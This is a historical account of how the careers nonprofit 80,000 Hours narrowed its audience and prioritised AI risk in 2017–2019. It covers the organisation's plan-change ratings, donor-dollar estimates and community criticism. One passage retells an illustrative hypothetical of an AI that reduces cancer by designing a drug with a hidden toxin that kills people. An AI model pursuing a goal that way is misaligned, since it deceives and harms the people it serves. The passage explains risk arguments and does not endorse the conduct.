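# How 80,000 Hours narrowed its audience and turned towards AI risk, 2017–2019

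## What 80,000 Hours changed between 2017 and 2019

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free careers advice to people who want to do good. It is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. Its founders started it in 2011. 80,000 Hours (2016) recalled in its December annual review that they were trying to plan their own careers at the time and could find no good advice on questions such as whether to work for a nonprofit or donate to one. The staff research careers, publish their findings on a website and talk to a small share of readers one-on-one. There were about four full-time staff in 2016 and the equivalent of 12.6 by the end of 2018.

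80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of helping others that do the most good. It was legally part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, but ran itself in practice. It also brought many people into the movement. In its December 2018 review, 80,000 Hours cited a survey of the movement in which 25% of the people who got involved in 2018 had first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours, compared with 9% in 2016. Effective altruists disagree about which problems to prioritise. Some work on global health or factory farming. Others accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, which often leads to work on risks of human extinction, such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

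Between 2017 and 2019, 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus from any talented graduate who wanted to do good to people with a fair chance of entering a short list of careers. It also changed which problems it steered people towards, putting AI first. Neither change required the other, and they did not happen at quite the same time.

### How 80,000 Hours counted its results

The organisation's main measure was the plan change, a case in which someone tells 80,000 Hours that its advice led them to switch to a career plan they expect to do more good. Staff found these cases through surveys and by asking the people they advised. They then rated each case by its expected counterfactual impact, meaning the difference the advice made compared with what would have happened without it. For instance, Michael Page, a lawyer who gave most of his income to charity, left to work at the Centre for Effective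 Altruism after reading an 80,000 Hours article. He estimated a 75% chance that he would otherwise still have been earning money to give away, and a 50% chance that he would be doing so five years later. The staff therefore took credit mainly for bringing his move forward.

Until 2017 the ratings were 0.1, 1 and 10. That year the staff added ratings of 100 and 1,000. They intended each rating of 1 or higher to be worth roughly ten of the rating below it. The typical cases in this table come from an appendix to the December 2018 review, where 80,000 Hours explained the system.

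| Class | Typical case | Average value, 2017 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rated-1 | Someone pledges to give 10% of their income to effective charities | $7,000 |
| Rated-10 | Someone starts graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety | $100,000 |
| Rated-100 | Someone becomes an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI or at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | $1.6 million |
| Rated-1000 | Like a rated-100 case, with about ten times the impact (one case by the end of 2018) | $20 million |

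The values are in donor dollars, meaning the extra donations that 80,000 Hours' donors would consider as valuable as a given plan change. They are rough; the $7,000, for example, is an average over a random sample of ten cases. Taken at face value, they make a plan change in each class worth 12 to 16 times as much as one in the class below, and the staff agreed that their scale was too compressed. 80,000 Hours called the sum of all the ratings impact-adjusted significant plan changes, or IASPC. Two changes rated 10 and one rated 1 made 21 points.

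### The starting point in December 2016

At the end of 2016, 80,000 Hours still wanted to reach as many promising graduates as it could. It aimed to become the default source of careers advice for talented people in their twenties who wanted to do good. Its staff estimated that advertising to the most interested 30% of students at the world's top 20 English-speaking universities would cost about £60,000 a year, and putting most of them through a workshop about £800,000. In the longer term, they hoped to advise everyone. They had spent much of the year on a new online career guide of more than 20,000 words and had given 48 workshops to over 2,000 people.

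However, rated-1 changes rose from 144 in 2015 to 653 in 2016, while rated-10 changes, then the most valuable class, rose only from 11 to 19, or by 73%. (The staff described the rated-1 growth as a tripling, but by their own figures the number more than quadrupled.) 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) gives this difference in growth as the reason for choosing "upgrading" over introductory work. Upgrading meant helping readers who were already engaged to enter the careers that 80,000 Hours rated most highly, while introductory work meant bringing its ideas to new people.

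The choice was tentative at first. The staff planned to spend the first third of 2017 on upgrading, the second on introductory content and the last on outreach. They also aimed to triple IASPC again, from 150 points a month to 450. They decided against expanding one-on-one advice, except possibly for very promising people, because workshops seemed much more efficient. A four-hour workshop for 30 people led to about three plan changes, which would have taken an adviser some 24 hours of one-on-one work.

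### From workshops to priority paths, 2017

That last decision lasted about two months. In February 2017 80,000 Hours stopped giving workshops and moved its in-person staff entirely to one-on-one advice, partly because appeals on its specialist pages had begun to attract unusually promising applicants. Applicants wrote out their plans and questions, then had a 30- to 60-minute call with an adviser. The adviser helped them narrow down their options, suggested reading, and offered introductions to people in the field and leads on jobs or funding.

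Few visitors to the 80,000 Hours website went on to apply for advice. In September 2017, which the organisation considered a typical month, the site had 162,640 visitors. Of these, 3,042 spent at least five minutes on an article about a particular career or global problem, and 225 applied for advice. The staff put 43 of the applicants in tier 1, roughly the top fifth, based on their prospects in a favoured career, their focus on impact and how much advice could help them. Advisers spoke to 41 people. The staff expected that month's work to lead to about four rated-10 changes within six months and eight within 18.

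Next, in June, the staff replaced the tripling target with a single goal of 40 rated-10 plan changes for the year. They were going to miss the old target anyway, and most of the projects they had lined up to meet it were better at producing small plan changes than large ones. By the end of November they had recorded 50 rated-10 changes.

In 2017, 80,000 Hours drew up its first explicit list of priority paths, the careers it most wanted readers to enter. To choose them, the staff surveyed leaders in the effective altruism community, analysed what was holding back work on the top problems, and considered which careers they could most easily help people enter. The list included several paths they had previously paid less attention to: AI policy and strategy, expertise on China, work on biorisk (the risk of catastrophic pandemics), and research and policy work on decision-making.

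The staff continued their introductory work but put little new effort into growing it. They still published general articles, including one on how to be more productive that drew 176,913 views. They made a trial video of one part of the career guide, then shelved the idea of filming the rest. They also spent $11,000 on Facebook adverts aimed at students and recent graduates of top universities. The adverts brought in about 3,500 newsletter subscribers but only 13 applications for advice within six months, and the staff chose not to scale up the campaign.

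### Rated-100 changes and tier 1 readers, 2018

For 2018, the staff raised their target again, from changes rated 10 to changes rated 100. They shifted the emphasis of their mission towards "filling key roles in most pressing problems" and away from helping "as many people as possible find high impact careers". This narrowed the audience to people with stronger prospects and qualifications. The staff also decided to focus more on people aged 25 to 32 than on those aged 20 to 25, since few people in their early twenties can step into a senior job.

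Tier 1 had started as a cutoff for deciding whom to call, but in 2018 it became a description of the reader the whole website should attract. 80,000 Hours gave the example of someone who had studied computer science at one of the world's top 20 universities, had read the organisation's material on AI safety and wanted help getting into a relevant graduate programme. The staff thought their podcast suited such people best. They released 34 episodes that year, many of them two or three hours long, and subscribers rose from 4,000 to 15,000. The website's visitor numbers stayed flat at 1.6 million, but the time people spent with the content each month grew by 60%.

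The staff could not meet demand for one-on-one advice. They closed applications at the start of the year and opened a waiting list, which 3,800 people joined although nobody was promoting it. Advisers spoke to 217 people. The staff also tried two narrower services: advice from a specialist in AI policy, and headhunting for particular vacancies.

The December 2018 review has these counts of newly recorded plan changes:

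| Class | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated-1 | 653 | 632 | 487 |
| Rated-10 | 16 | 50 | 38 |
| Rated-100 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

The figures in the 2017 review differ slightly because the staff revised ratings as they learned more. They originally counted 19 rated-10 changes for 2016, but reduced this to 16 when they split the top class to create a separate one for rated-100 changes. They later lowered their count of rated-100 changes for 2017 from three to two.

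The table shows fewer small changes and more large ones, which fits the new strategy, but the strategy may explain only part of the shift. Staff entered a plan change in the year they heard about it or re-rated it, which could be long after the advice that led to it. In 2017 they put the average time between someone first engaging with the website and reporting a rated-10 change at about two years. The ten rated-100 changes of 2018 therefore probably owe a good deal to work done before 80,000 Hours made such changes its target. Staff attributed the drop in rated-1 changes mainly to making less effort to track them. They also thought they had applied a stricter standard to rated-10 changes in 2018 and had undercounted them by around 20%.

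### How the problems changed

80,000 Hours was already concerned with AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, before it narrowed its audience. It had published a guide to AI safety research as a career in 2015, and by the end of 2016 its staff had identified 46 people with a relevant technical background who wanted to enter the field and had changed their plans because of 80,000 Hours. Few of the most valuable plan changes were in AI, however. Of the 32 that 80,000 Hours had rated 10 over 2015 and 2016, half involved jobs at effective altruism organisations, five involved well-paid work taken in order to donate, and only four involved AI safety research, support for it, or graduate study in machine learning.

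A year later the staff called technical AI safety their largest focus area. By then, more than 15 people were in graduate school aiming to do technical AI safety research because of 80,000 Hours, and others had turned to AI policy or operations jobs at AI research organisations. The next largest group, nine people, worked at effective altruism organisations. In the same review, the staff still cited valuable plan changes in global poverty and animal welfare.

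By December 2018, 80,000 Hours had named five problems as its main focus: AI, biorisk, research into which global problems deserve priority, building the effective altruism movement, and improving how institutions make decisions. All of the plan changes rated 100 and most of those rated 10 concerned either global catastrophic risks or "meta" work, which helps other people do more good, for example by building effective altruism. These categories are broader than AI safety. One case 80,000 Hours singled out was a doctor named Cassidy, who found its website while searching online for ways to have more impact with her career and, after advice from the staff, moved into biorisk research at Oxford.

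### The key ideas page and the other changes of 2019

The 2016 career guide was still the website's main introduction, but the staff had come to think it too basic for tier 1 readers. During 2018 they drafted about half of a "key ideas" series to replace it. In the autumn they realised that a summary of the series, together with their existing articles, would be enough. They later wrote in *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours' page listing its errors, that realising this sooner could have fixed the site's main problem a year earlier. The key ideas page replaced the career guide in 2019. It begins with the big picture and ends with practical next steps, and the staff used it to be much more open about which problems they put first.

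In a smaller change in April 2019, 80,000 Hours removed the newsletter sign-up appeal from its home page because staff believed it mostly attracted people who were not very engaged. Sign-ups fell by about 40%. In November, staff found that people who had signed up through the appeal opened emails at much the same rate as other subscribers, and they put it back.

For 2019, the staff also planned to move from the San Francisco Bay Area to London, hire about five people, advise 100 to 400 people and fix the way they measured their impact. They made the move and advised about 200 people. After learning that they had overstated their impact, they dropped the IASPC metric instead of fixing it and put about a year of one person's work into two new systems. The first was a quicker way to rate a wide range of plan changes by set criteria, and the second was a deeper investigation of the few that mattered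 most.

80,000 Hours (2020) prepared its review of 2019 in November 2019 and published it in April 2020, after hearing from its largest donors. Its modest goals for 2020 were to keep every programme running, increase the number of plan changes and add the equivalent of 2.5 staff. In *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, chief executive Benjamin Todd (2021) estimated that neither 2018 nor 2019 had produced as many plan changes as 2017, and called this disappointing given the higher budget.

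### The division of effort in April 2020

In April 2020, 80,000 Hours said on the Effective Altruism Forum how it planned to divide its work. It would devote at least half to English speakers aged 20 to 35 who had a chance of about 5% or more of entering a priority path. About 30% would go to other ways of tackling its priority problems, which now included nuclear security and extreme climate risks, or to problems that might later become priorities. The remaining 20% would go to everything else.

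The balance differed between programmes. Around a fifth of podcast episodes and of the work on the job board would cover a wider range of problems, including global health and factory farming. One-on-one advice would go almost entirely to the core audience, and advisers could speak to only about 20% of applicants. None of the priority paths were in global health or factory farming, and the staff did not plan to write new detailed articles on either. They hoped other groups would serve people interested in those problems, people under 20 or over 35, and anyone who wanted advice in a language other than English.

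## Why 80,000 Hours chose a smaller audience and AI-led priorities

80,000 Hours had separate arguments for advising fewer people and for prioritising AI. A careers service could accept only the argument for a smaller audience and look for a few people to found global health charities, or accept only the argument for AI and try to interest millions of people in its dangers. 80,000 Hours also made the argument for AI earlier, announcing its profile of the problem in *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) before it narrowed its audience.

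### The most valuable plan changes

The argument for a smaller audience starts from the claim that a few career changes produce most of the good. At the end of 2017, staff listed the ten most valuable plan changes they had recorded and estimated the worth of each in donor dollars, measured against donations for building effective altruism or improving the long-term future. They adjusted for what would have happened anyway, the chance that the person would drop out, and delays before the benefits arrived. In most cases they also asked at least two outsiders for estimates and combined the results. For the other plan changes, they multiplied the number in each class by a rough average value.

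80,000 Hours reached these totals:

| Plan changes | Estimated value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| The most valuable one | $20.0 million | 36% |
| The next nine | $15.2 million | 27% |
| 90 others rated 10 | $9.0 million | 16% |
| About 1,500 rated 1 | $10.5 million | 19% |
| About 1,600 rated 0.1 | $1.1 million | 2% |
| Total | $55.8 million | 100% |

The top ten came to $35.2 million, or 63% of the value from 0.3% of the plan changes.

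Staff were very unsure about individual cases. They gave the top one a range from $700,000 to $60 million, and thought that a year earlier they would have valued it at only about $3 million. For two of the ten, the range went below zero, meaning the change might have done harm. Less than a third of the $35.2 million came from work or donations that had already happened, and the rest was a forecast. Still, the pattern does not depend on the biggest case. Without it, the next nine would make up 42% of the remaining value and the rated-1 changes 29%.

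The figures also depend on the staff's choice of problems, because they compare each plan change with donations to the causes those donors favoured. Someone more concerned with global poverty would see more value in the broad audience. By the end of 2017, 318 people had pledged to give part of their income to effective charities and said they probably would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. Giving What We Can, which runs the pledge, estimated that each one led to $60,000 of extra donations, which would make $19 million in all. Staff thought that might be a little high, and calculated $6.4 million using a cautious $20,000 each. They expected about 60% of the money to go to global poverty. Even $20,000 per pledge is nearly three times the $7,000 average they used for rated-1 changes.

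### What it cost to find them

Aiming for large changes makes sense only if an organisation can get more of them at a reasonable price. Staff tested this with their figures for September 2017, when they advised 41 people and expected this to lead to eight changes rated 10 within 18 months. The organisation spent $65,000 that month, or about $8,100 per expected change.

The $8,100 figure leaves out the good that staff could have done in other jobs. Including it raised the cost to about $42,000. Staff put the average value of a recent rated-10 change at about $110,000, which is 13.6 times the money spent and 2.6 times the full cost. The eight changes were a forecast, and staff called the 18-month success rate a "rough estimate". But the $65,000 covered everything 80,000 Hours did that month, including work that would produce results later.

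In the same month, staff confirmed 20 rated-1 changes by people who had used only the website. At $7,000 each, those were worth $140,000, compared with about $800,000 for the eight expected rated-10 changes. However, this comparison is biased towards the new approach, because most staff time was going into it while the introductory articles were getting little new work. The trial of Facebook adverts is a better guide to what extra outreach would have achieved. Staff estimated that growing the audience through adverts would cost between $400 and $6,000 per IASPC point, compared with under $500 for their existing work, so adverts were probably worse value, though they might have been about as good.

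The best evidence for one-on-one advice came from the appeal for applicants at the end of the website's article on AI. The article had about 3,000 visitors a month, one or two of whom became excellent candidates. Staff found that an hour advising such people produced more IASPC than an hour spent on workshops, though workshops reached more people.

Introductory work was still needed. Of the people who made rated-10 changes in 2017, 69% had previously made a change rated 1, so some of the small changes that staff were giving up on would have grown into large ones. That took about two years on average, so the loss would not have shown up in the results straight away.

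### The other reasons for advising fewer people

The staff chose rated-100 changes as their target for 2018 because they thought it would be easier to get one more of them than 100 more rated-1 changes. They had also put less effort into such large changes before, so they expected to find easy improvements. Rated-1000 changes would have required very different programmes. The staff were less sure that rated-100 changes were a better target than rated-10 changes, and their estimates for specific projects only slightly favoured rated-100 changes.

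The December 2017 review gives several further reasons. Staff thought it was easier to start with a narrow audience and broaden it later than the reverse. They expected to learn more by trying for changes rated 100, since they had so few examples, and thought a small, committed group would find it easier to coordinate. They also thought large effects on a few people would be easier to demonstrate, which would help them judge their plans and raise money. This last reason looks weaker in hindsight, because staff lowered their estimates for some of the top cases after follow-up interviews in 2019.

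80,000 Hours' donors also preferred large plan changes, which mattered a good deal because five donors had supplied 85% of the money in the previous fundraising round. Their preference was a practical reason to narrow the audience, but it is weak evidence about whether doing so helps the world more.

Leaders in effective altruism agreed with the strategy. In August 2017, 22 people at a leaders' meeting answered a survey about what most limited the movement. They thought the main problem was getting people already involved into the best opportunities and helping them achieve more there. But 80,000 Hours had chosen upgrading eight months earlier, so the survey can only have confirmed its decision. Many of the leaders also ran organisations that were trying to hire, and may have noticed a shortage of recruits more readily than a shortage of newcomers.

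Staff also worried that simplifying complex advice for a mass audience distorted it. Their main example was career capital, meaning the skills, connections and reputation that help someone do more good later. The career guide recommended building it early, and some committed readers took this as a reason to go into consulting or software engineering. Staff rarely thought these were the best start for someone focused on their top problems. They concluded that long articles, podcasts and conversations were safer ways to give complex advice.

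The mass format only partly caused this. Staff had overemphasised flexible skills and had ranked consulting first in their own list of careers. A year later they still had not published a correction. Committed readers could also misunderstand the longer material. In early 2020, a staff member informally polled several people highly engaged in effective altruism. 80,000 Hours later reported that these people thought it valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-term future, two to five times as highly as it really did.

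### The survey behind the dollar values

To value the top plan changes, staff drew heavily on another survey, which they ran mostly at the same August 2017 meeting and published as 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017). The 38 respondents came mainly from 17 organisations, and not all answered every question. Staff asked, among other things, how much money respondents would have needed to make up for a typical recent hire being unavailable to anyone for three years.

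| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Senior hire | $7.6 million ($3.6 million without one outlier) | $1.0 million |
| Junior hire | $1.2 million | $250,000 |

A few very high answers pulled the averages far above the medians. In the December 2017 review, staff used averages of $3.6 million and $1.2 million to work out the cost of their own time. Using the medians would have cut those figures by more than 70%.

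Respondents had little time to think about these questions, and many of them gave reversed answers to one of the harder ones. They were also valuing people they had already selected and trained, so a newcomer would be worth less. In 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018), leaders again said they would give up large donations to keep their latest hires, and half would even have given up two suitable hires in two years' time. But at the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours' staff decided they should have been more sceptical of such answers. Among other things, they had given too little thought to how much senior staff time new recruits take up. They did not think this changed their core advice.

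The survey's faults probably affect the large plan changes more than the small ones. Many of the large changes involved taking a job, which staff valued using the survey, while a typical rated-1 change was a pledge of money. If the 100 largest changes were really worth only a quarter of the estimate, their total value would be about $11 million, slightly less than that of all the smaller changes combined. The estimate for the smaller changes is also uncertain, because a sample of ten could easily miss a rare but very valuable case. If their true average were about $23,500 instead of $7,000, the 1,500 rated-1 changes would be worth as much as the original estimate for the top ten.

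It is therefore uncertain whether a few people accounted for most of the value, but much more likely that a typical large change was worth many times a typical small one. Even if the estimated value of the 100 largest changes were cut by three-quarters, they would be worth an average of $110,000 each. This justifies giving scarce advising time to the people most likely to make large changes, but it does not show that introductory work was a poor use of effort.

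In the December 2018 review, Todd also compared costs and benefits in years of work, which doesn't rely on the survey. Staff believed that a typical change rated 100 added at least a year of work on a top problem, and that this was about as useful as a year of their own work. Each change had taken a little under half a year of staff time, plus $45,000. The comparison supports the same conclusion, though it still depends on the staff's judgement of what people would have done without them.

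### Could staff tell which readers mattered?

A narrow strategy also requires some way of recognising the right people. Advisers could read an applicant's plans before offering a call, but staff knew much less about visitors to the website. For example, when they removed the newsletter appeal in April 2019, they knew that sign-ups would fall sharply, but they waited about eight months to check whether the people they were losing were any less engaged. Email open rates suggested they were not. Peter Hartree, who led the technical team, concluded that he had been overconfident and should have analysed the data earlier.

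Opening an email is weak evidence that someone will enter a priority path, so the lost subscribers may still have been less promising. But staff had cut sign-ups by about 40% based on an assumption they had not tested. This may also have made their results harder to measure, because newsletter subscribers were much more likely to fill in the survey staff used to find plan changes, and appeals on the podcast were much less effective at getting responses.

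### From future generations to AI

The case for putting AI first begins with future generations. Todd's 2017 article for 80,000 Hours, *The case for reducing existential risks*, which staff later updated, argued that their interests matter and that there could be vastly more people in the future than there are today. It quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people might live over the next 10 million years, but none of them would if humanity went extinct. Even a small reduction in the risk of extinction might therefore do more good than a large benefit to people alive now.

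This assumes that future people's lives will be worth living. It also assumes that it matters whether those people ever exist, which some philosophers deny. Staff at 80,000 Hours thought their podcast interview *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters* was probably their most in-depth discussion of the subject.

Todd then argued that the biggest risks are man-made. He cited an estimate that natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes had at most about a 1 in 300 chance of causing extinction in a century. He thought nuclear war was at least as likely to end civilisation. For AI, he used a 2017 survey of 350 researchers. They gave a 75% chance of machines that could do every job better than people by the end of the century, and a 5% chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Multiplying the two gives a risk of about 4%,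 but this is very rough because the researchers' forecasts varied greatly with the wording of the question.

In *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (2017), Robert Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' research director, explained how AI could cause a disaster. He imagined a system whose owners ask it to reduce cancer. It does exactly that by designing a popular drug that prevents cancer but contains a hidden toxin, which kills people years later, before they are old enough to develop the disease. Wiblin estimated a 1–10% chance of a serious AI catastrophe within 100 years.

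Finally, very few people were working on the problem. Todd estimated that the world spent over $300 billion a year on climate change, $1 billion on preventing extreme pandemics and $10 million on AI safety research. He expected this neglect because most of the benefits of reducing these risks go to people in other countries or to future generations, who cannot vote or pay for them. Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide worked directly on making AI safe. He scored the problem 15 out of 16 for scale and 8 out of 12 for neglectedness, but only 4 out of 8 for how easily people could make progress. He thought doubling the effort would cut the risk by about a hundredth.

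Todd thought extinction risks might deserve priority even if future generations did not count. If $100 billion reduced the risk by one percentage point, it would save about 100 million people alive today in expectation, at $1,000 each. The Against Malaria Foundation, a leading global health charity, saved a life for about $7,500. But the $1,000 figure depends on a guess about how much the money would reduce the risk. The researcher Greg Lewis made a more detailed estimate of about $300,000 per life. Todd replied that Lewis had assumed too low a risk. If Lewis was right, the malaria charity saved about 40 times as many people for the same money, and the case for putting extinction risk first depended on counting future generations.

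People also disagreed about AI itself. Wiblin cited the economist Robin Hanson, who expected machines to overtake people too gradually for any one machine to become dominant, and others who thought advanced AI was very far off. He compared safety research to fire insurance, which is worth buying even if your house will probably never burn down. This is a good reply to people who are merely unsure about the danger, but it assumes that early safety research will help later. Wiblin accepted that new methods of building AI might make early research obsolete, though he thought it would still help to have a research community in place. In July 2020, 80,000 Hours released an interview with Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who supported work on AI safety but thought the classic arguments for it had received too little scrutiny.

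The field was still small in 2022, when Hilton rewrote the AI profile for 80,000 Hours. Estimates then put it at about 300 people and $50 million a year.

### People or money

An important and neglected problem might need donations rather than more staff, in which case a careers service could do more good by encouraging people to earn money and give it away. Wiblin wrote that AI safety had "a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers". A year later, Todd described all of the organisation's priority areas as limited more by skills than by money.

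The 2017 survey of leaders supports this, with answers that depend less on the doubtful dollar values. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated how much their organisations were limited by a lack of talented people at 2.5, and by a lack of funding at 1.2. They thought that doubling their pool of good applicants would let them do 49% more good, compared with 28% for doubling their funding. Those averages give more weight to larger organisations, and the unweighted figures are closer, at 48% and 36%.

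The respondents were not neutral, however. The median respondent also rated donations for the long-term future as 20 times as cost-effective as donations for global development. When 80,000 Hours announced the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, one respondent warned of groupthink, counting about 26 people from organisations that worked on the far future or on building the movement, and fewer than five from those working on poverty or animals. Wiblin replied that the article listed the organisations, and that researchers who specialised in comparing causes had given similar answers. He agreed that GiveWell, a large charity evaluator focused mainly on global poverty, had too little say in the result.

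Organisations that wanted more staff could not necessarily absorb more applicants. One respondent thought the difficulty was "coming to trust and train people rather than a shortage of people". For the movement as a whole, more leaders wanted government and policy expertise (23 respondents), good judgement (21) and management (18) than technical expertise in AI (14). In April 2019, staff wrote that their talk of "talent gaps" had caused confusion and that it was more useful to name the specific skills each problem needed. A shortage of particular skills is a better reason for a small audience than a general shortage of talent, since most new readers would not have those skills.

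## What critics objected to and how 80,000 Hours replied

### Discouraged readers

Many readers lacked the skills that 80,000 Hours was looking for, and some found its advice disheartening. In late 2018, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, reported that friends who read the website usually came away demoralised and hopeless. The critic also complained that the site had almost no concrete advice on back-up plans, though most people who aimed for the recommended careers would end up needing one. They added that the site scored careers from 1 to 5 for ease of entry without explaining the scores, and that its quiz recommended the British civil service whatever answers the critic gave, without asking whether they were British.

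Another forum user thought the advice suited only people as able as the top half of Oxford students, and that it implied someone who earned $200,000 a year and gave away $60,000 was a failure. Todd replied that persuading such a person to donate would count as roughly a rated-10 plan change, among the organisation's best 150 ever, if the money went to the long-term future. A reader worked out that the same $60,000 a year given to global health would probably count as only a rated-1 change. In 80,000 Hours' 2018 survey, leaders' median answers implied that a donation to the long-term future did about 32 times as much good as one to global health. Broader careers advice would not have helped donors who felt undervalued for this reason, because the low rating came from the choice of problems.

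The job market added to the frustration. In early 2019, a pseudonymous forum post, *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, described 20 applications for positions in movement building and work on the long-term future. The applicant had ranked 16th out of about 6,000 German medical students and had published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work and produced no offers, though the applicant withdrew from three. They had often heard that the movement was short of talent, but after the rejections they felt the real message was "we meant capable people. Not you", while accepting that nobody had literally said so. They also knew several similarly qualified people who had each applied for at least five positions without success.

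In April 2019, a writer who was about to join 80,000 Hours conceded that its material featured too many jobs at effective altruism organisations because its staff knew those jobs best. The writer suggested that readers use the advice to rank their own options instead of measuring themselves against a single list of the world's best careers.

80,000 Hours gave its main reply in the appendix to its December 2018 review. Staff deeply regretted any harm to readers, but felt "fairly confident" that focusing on a narrower audience would let them do more good over the next few years. They said they did not have enough people to serve a broader audience as well, and that separating the two audiences would be hard because even mentioning the priority paths discouraged some readers. They promised to look for ways to make it clearer who the site was for and how competitive its top careers were. If the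 movement needed broader advice, they thought other groups should provide it.

Staff also believed that many readers were too pessimistic. They considered government jobs some of the best options, and thought a significant fraction of graduates could get one. In 2020, they added that about half the staff of effective altruism organisations had not attended one of the world's top 20 universities. This is only mildly reassuring, since the other half came from just 20 universities.

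80,000 Hours had already tried writing about less competitive careers, such as web design and allied health work. In the forum thread, staff said these articles took a long time to write, drew little attention and had not led to any plan changes that they knew of. One user objected that this showed only how existing readers responded, when broader advice was meant to attract new ones.

Nobody knew how many people the advice had discouraged. Respondents to 80,000 Hours' own survey overwhelmingly called its content motivating, even when staff asked for negative feedback. But people who had given up on the site were unlikely to fill in its survey. Todd acknowledged in the main 2018 review that it was easy to count the people the content attracted but hard to find those it had put off.

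In February 2020, 80,000 Hours published *Anonymous contributors answer* (2020), which included further criticism from people whose work it admired. One contributor thought it would be reasonable for 80,000 Hours to work privately with a small elite, but objected that it published its advice to everyone and that many readers concluded they had nothing to offer. Another called it "crazy" to act as though there were only about ten legitimate careers, and said that making AI safe would take managers, writers, government officials and security experts as well as researchers.

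Some people who wanted a larger audience still wanted a selective one. One contributor proposed hiring ten people, each to organise ten influential American campuses, so that future politicians and philanthropists would learn about effective altruism. This was close to what 80,000 Hours had hoped to do in 2016.

### The main way into effective altruism

A commenter in the 2018 thread observed that local groups were sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours before any screening, even though most of them were poor candidates for its priority paths. The organisation could choose whom to advise but had much less control over who read its website.

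80,000 Hours had a large influence on newcomers to effective altruism. A survey found that 25% of those who joined in 2018 had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours, but this probably exaggerates its influence, because the survey took place partway through the year and missed many of the people who joined in 2018. A year later, Moss, in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, put the figure at 17% for 2018 and 2019 together, still more than for any other source. Rethink Priorities, the research group behind the surveys, found that the figure was 16.5% among people who joined in 2020, just behind personal contacts at 17.1%.

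Among all respondents, including long-standing members, the share who had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours rose from 8% in 2018 to 9.6% in 2019 and 13.5% in *EA Survey 2022*. Many more people found the organisation after hearing of effective altruism elsewhere. In 2019, 47.8% of respondents said it had been important in getting them involved. But only two of the 29 leaders whom 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2018 said it had helped to involve them. Many leaders had joined before the website became popular, so it was influencing the next generation of members more than the current leaders.

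Todd accepted that 80,000 Hours had made the community more focused on longtermism. Members who worked on other problems had reason to care about this, even if they never wanted advice from 80,000 Hours.

When 80,000 Hours explained its plans on the forum in April 2020, the most detailed objection came from Sam, a former community organiser who posted as weeatquince. Sam had spent years trying to build "cause-impartial" groups, which would welcome people whatever problem they worked on and encourage them to switch if the evidence changed. Sam thought 80,000 Hours was making this harder. One person had drifted away from the movement because it seemed to be only about the long-term future, citing 80,000 Hours as evidence. Another had "pretended to be super interested in AI" to get careers advice. Sam had also suspected their own adviser of a hidden agenda to push them towards AI. Other people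 worried about a "bait and switch", in which the movement offered open-minded help with doing good when it had already settled on the answer.

Todd sympathised with people who felt misled, and said this was one reason the key ideas page was so open about the organisation's priorities. He thought that promoting a wider range of causes could make the problem worse, because readers would reasonably assume that staff believed in whatever they promoted. He also thought that leaving out the ranking of problems would remove some of the most useful advice. The organisation had only about 14 staff for six priority areas. Todd wanted careers advice on global poverty and animal welfare to come from people who prioritised each of those causes.

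Sam replied that people can have strong opinions and still give impartial advice, as civil servants do for ministers. When coaching people with different values, Sam asked how much they cared about one person, 100 pigs or people living in 100 years, and built a plan from their answers. Sam also suggested that 80,000 Hours let trusted groups use its name to advise on other causes.

Todd then explained that his main reason was his belief that some problems offered far more chance to do good than others, so time spent on the rest could have done much more good elsewhere. Difficulties of communication were a lesser reason. 80,000 Hours existed to improve other people's lives, and he thought its duty to those people mattered even more than its duty to readers. He admitted that it had sometimes presented itself as a more general source of advice than it was. Michelle Hutchinson, who led the advising,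 added that advisers had been too prescriptive and were trying to correct this.

Sam eventually called it "overly harsh" to say that 80,000 Hours was clearly doing something wrong, but remained less certain than Todd about which causes mattered most. That difference explains most of their other disagreements. Treating problems equally wastes a great deal of effort if one is many times more important than another, but if nobody can be confident about the ranking, impartial advice does little harm and keeps people involved who may later change their minds. Either way, readers should know what their advisers believe. Sam's examples came from a few people some years earlier, before the key ideas page existed, so they are weak evidence about how newcomers felt in 2020.

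By then, 80,000 Hours had conceded part of the criticism, writing on its page of mistakes that it had paid too little attention to its effects on the movement's culture. Staff had concentrated on filling important jobs and assumed other organisations were better placed to guide the community. They had also worried that focusing on effective altruists would put off useful people outside the movement. They now thought that their long-run effects on culture might matter more than short-run plan changes, and began to give these effects some weight when choosing projects. The admission matters because the plan-change totals that staff had used to judge their strategy did not include such effects.

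### Gaps that other groups had to fill

One of the anonymous contributors in 2020 wanted more guidance for people who were not longtermists. Many people whom 80,000 Hours introduced to the movement cared about global poverty or animals, and some might need time before considering work on the far future. The contributor thought that even someone who cared overwhelmingly about future generations should want these people to stay.

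The April 2020 post left global health, factory farming, older readers and other languages to other groups. It also mentioned people who wanted to donate or campaign part-time without changing careers. Todd thought advice for people over 40 could be especially useful, because the movement was short of experience.

Staff later agreed that they should have said all this sooner. They had described their limits in annual reviews, but many people still assumed that 80,000 Hours would cover every kind of careers advice for effective altruists. Staff had drafted a post to correct this but did not prioritise publishing it. An earlier announcement might have encouraged other groups to start earlier. In the 2018 thread, a commenter had already suggested that 80,000 Hours might be crowding out people who could offer similar services.

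In 2018, a forum user suggested that 80,000 Hours set up a sister organisation for the broader audience. Staff had considered this and decided against it. They would have lost a key manager, they expected their donors to be less interested, and they did not know how to tell readers which organisation to use.

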